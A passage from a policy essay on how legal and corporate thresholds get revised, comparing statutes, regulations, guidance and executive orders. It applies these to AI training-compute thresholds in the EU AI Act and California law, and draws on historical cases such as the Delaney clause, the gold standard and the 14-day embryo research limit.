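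The number would clarify when a developer had to stop, but developers would still need to agree on when it could resume. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Someone would have to decide whether a new method was good enough. Larsen and colleagues want a third party to apply the standard and note that Pachocki does not name one.

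## Statute, regulation or guidance: where a threshold is written down

Anthropic can change its own thresholds with a vote of its board. When a threshold is in public law, its legal form determines who has to agree to a change. A president can cancel an executive order with one signature, while an agency may need years to revise a regulation.

### What it takes to change a number

A legislature changes a statute by passing another one. In the United States, that takes a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature.

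An agency can write binding regulations only if a statute gives it that power. The usual American procedure, called notice and comment, has four steps:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule, after White House staff have reviewed the draft if it is significant.
2. Anyone may send in comments.
3. The agency publishes the final rule, gives its reasons and answers the important comments.
4. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency reasoned badly or exceeded its powers.

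To change the number later, the agency repeats the procedure.

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it interprets the law or plans to apply it. The agency can usually revise it on its own. Guidance doesn't bind companies as a regulation does, but companies that depend on an agency's goodwill tend to follow it, as American blood centres did with the FDA's guidance.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government. It can start or stop a policy in a day, but it can't rewrite an agency's regulations. President Trump's 2025 order on radiation could only direct the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its rules, and the NRC still had to publish a proposal and take public comments.

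The European Union has a form of law between statute and regulation. EU legislators can let the Commission amend "non-essential" parts of a law through a delegated act. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, can rewrite the act, but it takes effect only if neither objects. The Commission used this procedure on July 14, 2026, to change the thresholds above which firms must put their derivatives trades through a clearing house. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission adopts delegated regulation amending RTS on clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2026), the act also sets out mechanisms that will trigger later reviews of the thresholds.

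| Form | Speed of change | Resistance to pressure | Legitimacy | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Usually slow | High, because a change needs a public vote | Strongest, because elected members choose the number | High until the legislature acts |
| Regulation | Months to many years | Moderate, because the agency's reasons must survive in court | Indirect, through the power the legislature gave | Good, because a proposal comes first |
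| EU delegated act | Faster than a new law | Moderate, because Parliament or Council can block it | Indirect, with an elected veto | Fairly good |
| Guidance | Fast if the agency is willing | Low | Weak, because nobody votes and the public may have no say | Low |
| Executive order | A day | Low after an election | An elected president, acting alone | Low after an election |

The ratings describe what each form allows, but the older cases show that practice can differ widely. The lifetime ban on blood donation lasted three decades although it was only guidance, while Congress suspended a statute, the Delaney clause, for saccharin in less than a year. The legal form sets the minimum time a change can take, but the actual time depends on whether the people with the power to make the change want to.

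### Whether rulemaking has "ossified"

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) how long OSHA took to issue 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010. The standards took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Only 39 of the 93 months came after OSHA had published a proposal.

Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards, and these took an average of 55 months. The other 49 must therefore have averaged about 100 months. Deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedure for at least three of the nine.

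Many legal scholars think American rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies can't issue necessary rules in a reasonable time. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior, which manages public lands and protects endangered species. They compared the years before 1976 with the later period, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified.

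| Interior Department rules | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |

Rules took longer in the second period, but the department still finished nearly all of them. Only 17 took five years or more. The public also benefited, because the National Park Service began to answer comments properly, which partly explains why its average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010), an earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, also found little support for ossification.

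Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the 2012 study started timing rules too late. In a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, the agency had spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and a year and a half finishing the rule. Pierce also argued that the 2012 study covered mostly routine rules, which agencies issue by the thousands without trouble. Ossification, he argued, affects the hundred or so rules each year that are controversial and expensive. He conceded that nobody had studied a large sample of those.

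The two sides are therefore mostly describing different rules. OSHA's record supports Pierce on how to measure the delay, since more than half of the time OSHA took passed before it proposed a rule. The Interior Department's record shows that notice and comment alone need not take years.

Whether a revised compute threshold would be a statute, a regulation or guidance matters a great deal, because the compute needed for a given capability falls while the rule is being written. If that compute halves every eight months, it would fall to about a third of its starting level during a one-year rulemaking. It would fall about 120-fold over 55 months, OSHA's average with a timetable, and about 3,000-fold over 93 months, so a threshold that took that long to issue would already be obsolete when it took effect.

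A threshold that triggers only reports and safety plans should be easier to revise than a limit on benzene. OSHA is slow partly because it must prove so much about each chemical. Legislators who want an AI threshold to change quickly can require less proof from the agency that sets it.

### Loper Bright and numbers set by agencies

For forty years, American courts followed a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. If a federal statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept the responsible agency's reading as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may give weight to the agency's view.

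Suppose Congress put duties on developers of "highly capable" models and didn't define the phrase. An agency might interpret it as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under *Chevron*, courts would probably have upheld that reading if it was reasonable. Now a judge could decide that the phrase means something else and strike down the threshold.

The result would be different if Congress had told the agency to set the number by regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts must still respect an express grant of discretion. The judge would ask only whether the agency had stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. The statute has to give the agency some discretion over the matter in question, and a general power to make rules isn't enough, according to a lawyer quoted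 in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 57 per cent of them, compared with more than 70 per cent in studies of *Chevron* cases. The outcome depended heavily on how the court read the statute. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where the judges found that Congress had given them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 where the judges found the statute unambiguous.

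The 16 wins make delegation look somewhat safer than it is, because a judge who has decided that the choice belongs to the agency will probably rule for it. The fall from 70 to 57 per cent is also hard to interpret. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published federal cases, warns that many obstacles make it hard to infer a deference doctrine's effect from win rates. For example, companies may now bring weaker cases that they wouldn't have tried under *Chevron*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) disputes Goodwin and Holm's interpretation of the fall and treats it as the ruling's intended effect.

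Judicial deference never helped an agency much when its statute was clear. The FDA lost its case over Orange No. 17 in 1987, when *Chevron* was in force, because the statute allowed no de minimis exception. At the argument in 2024, Justice Elena Kagan used artificial intelligence as an example of why agencies need discretion. Roll Call reported her saying that Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on that subject. Congress can still give agencies discretion, but it now has to do so in words that a court will recognise.

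*Loper Bright* is about federal statutes. It doesn't govern how California's courts read California's laws, and it has no bearing on the EU.

### Who can change the AI thresholds

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which better algorithms or more efficient hardware might make necessary. But the article sets no date for a review, and the Commission is the first to judge when a change is needed. The EU's new rules on clearing thresholds, by contrast, include mechanisms that start a review.

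In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Full legislation is not always much slower. The EU amended the AI Act itself in 2026, two years after publishing it, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

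California's SB 53 leaves changes to its threshold of 10²⁶ operations to the legislature. An earlier version let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature doesn't have to follow its recommendations.

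According to the text published by the California Department of Technology, the law also tells the department to consider factors including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two, while a capability test does badly on the first because it needs a trained model. The department is therefore likely to favour another compute threshold. It accepted public input only until June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure about the training compute of its Claude models.

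SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations until 2027. After that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset it every year by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board. Board members could have no financial interest in the companies they regulated. If the agency failed to adopt a regulation, 10²⁶ would have stayed in force.

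The agency would have had less freedom than this suggests, because the bill covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, and that figure stayed in the statute. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵, the law would still not have covered a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, because its training would have cost only about $28 million.

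In October 2023, President Biden set a threshold by executive order, the least durable form. It lasted less than fifteen months and ended because a new president revoked the order, not because of new evidence about compute. The same number remains in state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, traces the high compute thresholds in American state bills to Biden's order. But the Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state rules on AI, and such a law could remove California's threshold even if the state's legislature wanted to keep it.

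### Putting the duty in statute and the number in regulation

A common proposal is for legislators to write the duty into a statute and let an agency set the threshold. Elected representatives would decide what developers owe the public, and specialists would keep the threshold up to date. Congress did something similar with livestock drugs when it banned residues but let the FDA choose the test for detecting them.

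The main objection is that an easily changed number is also easy to weaken. A company that couldn't win a vote in the legislature might persuade a few officials, or the president who appoints them. The White House appears to have pushed the FDA to approve the two cosmetic dyes in 1986, and the NRC proposed to drop ALARA after the president told it to reconsider in an executive order. Notice and comment doesn't prevent this pressure, but it makes the result easier to criticise. The NRC had to publish its reasons, including its finding that no better model than LNT was ready for use.

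One study suggests that agencies change course less often than critics fear. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack studied regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron* between 2004 and 2024. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports that agencies rarely reversed the interpretations behind them. But those were statutory interpretations that had already survived a lawsuit. Lobbyists have many more opportunities to influence a number that officials must reconsider every year.

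The objection is strongest for a limit that keeps its meaning without revision, such as a radiation dose. A compute threshold meant to catch a given level of capability weakens as training methods improve, so a company that wants a weaker rule only has to prevent a revision. OSHA's limits likewise stayed weak because they were so hard to change. Opponents of SB 53 wanted the attorney general's power removed, so they also seem to have worried more that he would extend the law than that he would relax it.

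Legislators can limit the danger by delegating only part of the decision. For example, a statute could let the agency choose any threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, so that even a captured regulator couldn't raise it to 10²⁸ and exempt everyone. Judging by OSHA's record, a deadline would help too, but it isn't enough. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's version of *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce says that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines for rules.

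What happens after a missed deadline therefore matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 1047, the old threshold would have stayed in force, which would have rewarded anyone who preferred it and was able to delay a new one. A statute could instead lower the threshold by a set amount unless the agency gave reasons for a different figure. Large developers would then have a motive to help the agency finish on time. If nobody acted for several years, the threshold could fall far enough to cover small developers who pose little danger, though the lower end of the permitted range would limit how far it fell.

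## What made the rules brittle, and what the comparison cannot show

A statute that lowers a threshold by default removes the advantage that an existing number has over any replacement. That advantage was only one of the causes of delay in changing the older rules.

| Rule | Premise | Legal form | Refuted or disputed? | Revision lag | Direction of error | What forced change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
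| Ban on cancer-causing additives | Officials cannot judge small doses | Statute | Largely refuted | 9 years for pesticides; 40 and counting for colours | Too strict | Court rulings, then a bargain over children's safety |
| Zero-tolerance residue limits | Whatever a laboratory can detect is worth banning | Statute and regulation | Refuted as a measure of danger | About 4 years for EU imports | Too strict as tests improved; too lenient for DES | Different results at different ports |
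| Gold standard | A steady gold price keeps money's value steady | National law | Refuted by the end of 1930 | 9 months in Britain, nearly 6 years in France | Too strict | Depression and runs on currencies |
| Radiation limits and ALARA | No convincing evidence of a safe dose | Regulation | Disputed | Not measurable | Disputed | An executive order; change only proposed |
| Lifetime ban on blood donors | Blood centres cannot tell who has HIV | Guidance | Refuted | 5½ or 16 years | Too strict | Australian evidence, later a blood shortage |
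| Workplace chemical limits | A 1968 list protects workers | Regulation | Refuted for hundreds of limits | 37 years and counting | Too lenient | Nothing yet, for most |
| Training-compute thresholds | A fixed amount of compute marks a fixed capability | Statute | Refuted | Too early to measure | Too lenient for a given capability | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic's pause | Tests show in time when a model is dangerous | Company policy | Refuted in its 2023 form | 16 months | Disputed | A campaign inside the company |

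The errors run in both directions, so a rigid rule is not the same thing as a cautious one.

### Seven causes of brittleness

Absolute wording is the easiest cause to see. The Delaney clause has no qualifier like "significant" that would have let the FDA ignore a risk of one in 19 billion, and the blood ban excluded a man even if his only sexual encounter with another man was decades earlier. Under such wording, learning that a risk is tiny cannot change the decision. But softer wording isn't enough to keep a rule up to date. The Supreme Court read OSHA's statute as covering only significant risks, and most workplace exposure limits still haven't changed since 1971.

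Detection limits, the price of gold and training compute were all proxies, and what they stood for changed over time. Chemists bought better instruments, prices fell and developers found more efficient methods, so the rules' effects changed without anyone voting to change them. Radiation limits don't have this problem, because a millisievert stands for roughly the same exposure as it did in 1991. The dispute there is about what that exposure does to people.

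Some rules omit the belief that justified them. Flemming promised to return to Congress when the science improved, but his promise appears only in a hearing record, so the judges in 1987 had nothing in the clause that let them consider whether his premise still held. The NRC did better in 1991 by writing down why it was adopting the linear model. Thirty-five years later it could compare that reasoning with new studies, and it kept the model.

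Fear of blame helped preserve the ban on blood donors, but it can't explain the workplace limits, which are too lenient. A worker who falls ill after thirty years can seldom prove which exposure caused the illness.

Some groups gain from outdated rules. Makers of older pesticides kept their markets, creditors were repaid in money that bought more than the money they had lent, and employers avoided the cost of cleaner air. But nobody made money from the blood donor ban, and by 2010 the main blood collectors wanted to shorten it.

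A reputation for never bending can also delay a change, as it did for countries on the gold standard, but only while breaking the promise looks worse than keeping it. Anthropic had also staked its reputation on its promise to pause, yet it dropped that promise sixteen months after conceding that its tests fell short.

Finally, the burden of proof may protect the existing number. OSHA has to prove its case for each chemical, and the blood committee wanted research on a safe alternative that nobody in the United States had tried. The gold standard had no such protection, because a government could leave it overnight without proving anything to a court.

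Careful drafting can deal with wording, proxies, unstated premises and the burden of proof. It can do much less about blame, profit or pride.

### What a list of failures leaves out

All eight rules are on the list because they ran into trouble or serious critics said they had, so they can't show how often rigid rules fail and are weak evidence about why.

A collection of failed rules cannot show whether absolute wording makes failure more likely. Suppose one country has 100 rules with absolute wording and 100 without, and 20 of each kind outlive their evidence. Absolute wording makes no difference there. Another country has 100 absolute rules and 1,000 others, and again 20 of each kind fail. There, absolute wording goes with a tenfold higher risk of failure, 20 per cent against 2 per cent. A historian who collects only the failures finds 40 rules in either country, half of them absolute.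 To tell the two countries apart, she would also have to count the rules that stayed useful, which historians rarely study. The comparison also has seven causes for eight cases, and a list that long will fit almost any rule.

Comparisons within a case are better evidence. Congress suspended the ban on saccharin within a year but left the ban on Orange No. 17 in force. The two bans had nearly identical wording, so the difference is probably due to saccharin's popularity. The livestock version of the same ban let the FDA choose the test, and the agency adapted it to the risk without a new statute. The gold standard offers the most comparisons of this kind.

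Hindsight is a separate problem, because the date a premise failed looks clearer later than it did at the time. At the end of 1930, a central banker could still have taken falling prices for a brief slump. Anyone who said in 1977 that the saccharin ban had outlived its evidence was right partly by luck. People also remember the critics who turned out to be right. If researchers one day find that small doses of radiation are harmless, the petitioners of 2015 will seem prescient, although the finding would not make the evidence they had any stronger.

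Dating a failure from when an agency concedes it avoids some of this. But officials who fear the consequences of conceding will put it off, which can make the lag look too short.

The hardest thing to establish is what officials would have done under the same pressure without the rule. Officials with discretion have a mixed record. The FDA allowed Aramite, a known carcinogen, in food, and blood authorities in several countries acted too slowly in the early 1980s. Pesticides offer a nearly direct comparison, because the EPA could weigh costs and benefits for foods outside the Delaney clause, and those foods accounted for nearly half of the estimated cancer risk. In contrast, governments that left gold in the 1930s did not bring back the runaway inflation that the rule was meant to prevent. The White House's pressure on the FDA in 1986 happened to favour two dyes that were almost certainly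 harmless, but we don't know what later pressure would have favoured.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A fairer comparison needs a rigid rule that worked for a long time, such as Britain's legal limit on embryo research. Researchers there may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body will take shape.

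A committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, explains that the nervous system begins to develop at about 17 days, and the committee subtracted a few days to rule out any possibility of the embryo feeling pain. The primitive streak also mattered because it marks the start of a single individual. Once it has formed, an embryo can no longer split into twins.

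The committee wanted a limit that people who disagreed about embryos could accept. It did not claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 15. But *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) observes that the compromise later came to be seen as an ethical line. Almost every country that expressly permits embryo research adopted some version of the limit.

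In 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. The 14-day limit therefore stopped no experiments until 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos for 13 or 14 days and ended the work because of the rule.

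The limit held at first. The Nuffield Council ran a workshop after the two experiments, and the Council's former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, reported that participants saw no particular reason to expect rapid progress from growing embryos longer. He thought Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

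The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, moved sooner. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited growing human embryos beyond 14 days. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) describes how a working group spent 14 months on the revision. Most members wanted a longer limit and some dissented, but all finally agreed to take such research off the prohibited list.

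The 2021 guidelines did not set a new numerical limit. They called for public discussion in each country, after which specialist committees could consider individual projects if the public broadly supported them and local law allowed it. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published the criticism that research past day 14 now appeared in none of the guidelines' categories.

British law hasn't changed, but in 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates embryo research, recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Researchers would have to apply case by case, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Health Council of the Netherlands has also recommended 28 days, according to *Human embryo research*, a note by the law firm Bristows.

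On June 4, 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the government had no time to reform the 1990 act in the current session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On December 8, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) completed a much larger review and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The HFEA would approve and enforce a separate limit, of up to 30 days, for each project that went past day 14.

The 14-day limit has several features that made other rules brittle. Its wording is absolute, and politicians and scientists have often cited it as proof that regulators can keep a limit in place. It also uses the number of days as a proxy for development, and that proxy is becoming less reliable. Laboratories can now build embryo models from stem cells, and *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* points out that these can skip stages and don't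 always develop at a predictable pace. The ISSCR exempts them from the limit.

Yet the rule served well for decades. Features such as absolute wording affect what happens once a rule's premise fails or the rule starts to block something valuable, but they don't determine whether either will happen. The rule's success is also less impressive than it looks, because nobody could have broken the limit for most of that time, and it has been tested only since 2016.

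### Learning or erosion

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is suspicious of the timing. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she says the limit hardly restricted scientists when they agreed to it, and they began asking for an extension once they could reach it. The scientists who promise medical benefits also stand to gain most directly, and she thinks their earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated.

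The membership of the ISSCR's working group gives her argument some support. Two of the eleven members, Ali Brivanlou and Kathy Niakan, had co-authored the 2016 experiments, which stopped at the limit the group later loosened. But few people knew the science better, and ethicists and outside reviewers also took part.

Chan thinks a limit can move without being on a slippery slope. She compares it to a fence that people can stand behind to study the ground on the other side before they decide whether to move it. She adds that some slopes ought to be slippery, since opponents of votes for women or same-sex marriage could have called those reforms slippery slopes too.

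The flood-plain question also applies to the 14-day limit. Has anyone learned something new about the river, or has the land only become more valuable? The main arguments for a longer limit are about what researchers could learn about miscarriage, infertility and birth defects, not about evidence that the nervous system develops later than Warnock's committee thought. The committee reached 14 days by counting back from the start of the nervous system, partly out of worry about the embryo. The Nuffield Council's 30 days comes from the value of the research, because it would give researchers more scope to study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes.

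By that test the change looks like erosion, but the test works best for a rule with a factual premise. The 14-day limit was also a settlement about what a divided public would accept, so new evidence about public opinion is relevant. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people in Britain, 48 per cent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep it, 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research altogether and 23 per cent didn't know. Supporters of an extension outnumbered opponents but were not a majority, and quick answers about an unfamiliar subject are weak evidence. The Nuffield Council therefore also held a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Smajdor's objection applies to the summit too, because the participants depended on scientists to tell them what the benefits might be.

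If public consent justifies the limit, it matters whether the public is consulted before or after the limit changes. The ISSCR lifted its prohibition first and called for public discussion afterwards. According to a commentary published by the Royal Society of Canada, there was no legitimate reason for this order, and a public discussion could equally consider a shorter limit. Sawai and colleagues warned that people might think the ISSCR had broken a promise unilaterally, according to Kyoto University (2021). In Britain the consultation came first, and the old limit stays in force until Parliament votes. The British process therefore looks more like learning than the ISSCR's does.

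Clark and colleagues report another argument from their group, that scientists could first show what the original compromise had produced, both in knowledge of early development and in better care for patients. This would help to settle the matter by testing scientists' promises against results. If laboratories approach day 30 and researchers then ask for 45 days on the same grounds, Smajdor's suspicion will look justified.

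### Whether to keep an imperfect rule

The 14-day limit was somewhat arbitrary, but that alone is a poor reason to drop it. If we count mistakes, as Schauer does, an arbitrary limit can still do better than case-by-case judgment, but officials lose that advantage if they reopen the limit for every good argument. Warnock made a related point when she remarked that anyone can count to 14. An inspector can enforce the limit without deciding when an embryo begins to matter morally.

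Deciding case by case has another drawback. In *Problems with Minimalism*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that narrow rulings leave other people to decide the next case, and may well lead to more errors. The Nuffield Council's plan would have this drawback, because the HFEA would have to judge how many days each project needed. But Sunstein thinks a general preference for rules is no easier to defend than a general preference for narrow rulings.

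Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, suggests ways around the choice. For example, lawmakers can settle who is entitled to decide and leave the outcome to that person. The saccharin warning worked roughly this way, since it let each buyer choose whether to accept the risk. This approach would not work for donated blood, because a patient who needs a transfusion can't inspect the donor's history.

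Sunstein would also let officials and citizens relax a rule where it is too rigid. The FDA did so when it stopped treating a trace impurity as if it were the whole dye, and a court agreed. Someone who shares Schauer's view could object that officials who may relax a rule can also yield to pressure. The strength of that objection depends on who gains when the rule is relaxed and whether outsiders can see it happen.

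The Nuffield Council's proposal limits how far such softening could go. The HFEA could hold a project to 18 days if the research needed no more, but it could not allow 31, however persuasive the applicant. A regulator too generous to researchers could make many mistakes within the limit, but changing the limit would take a vote in Parliament.
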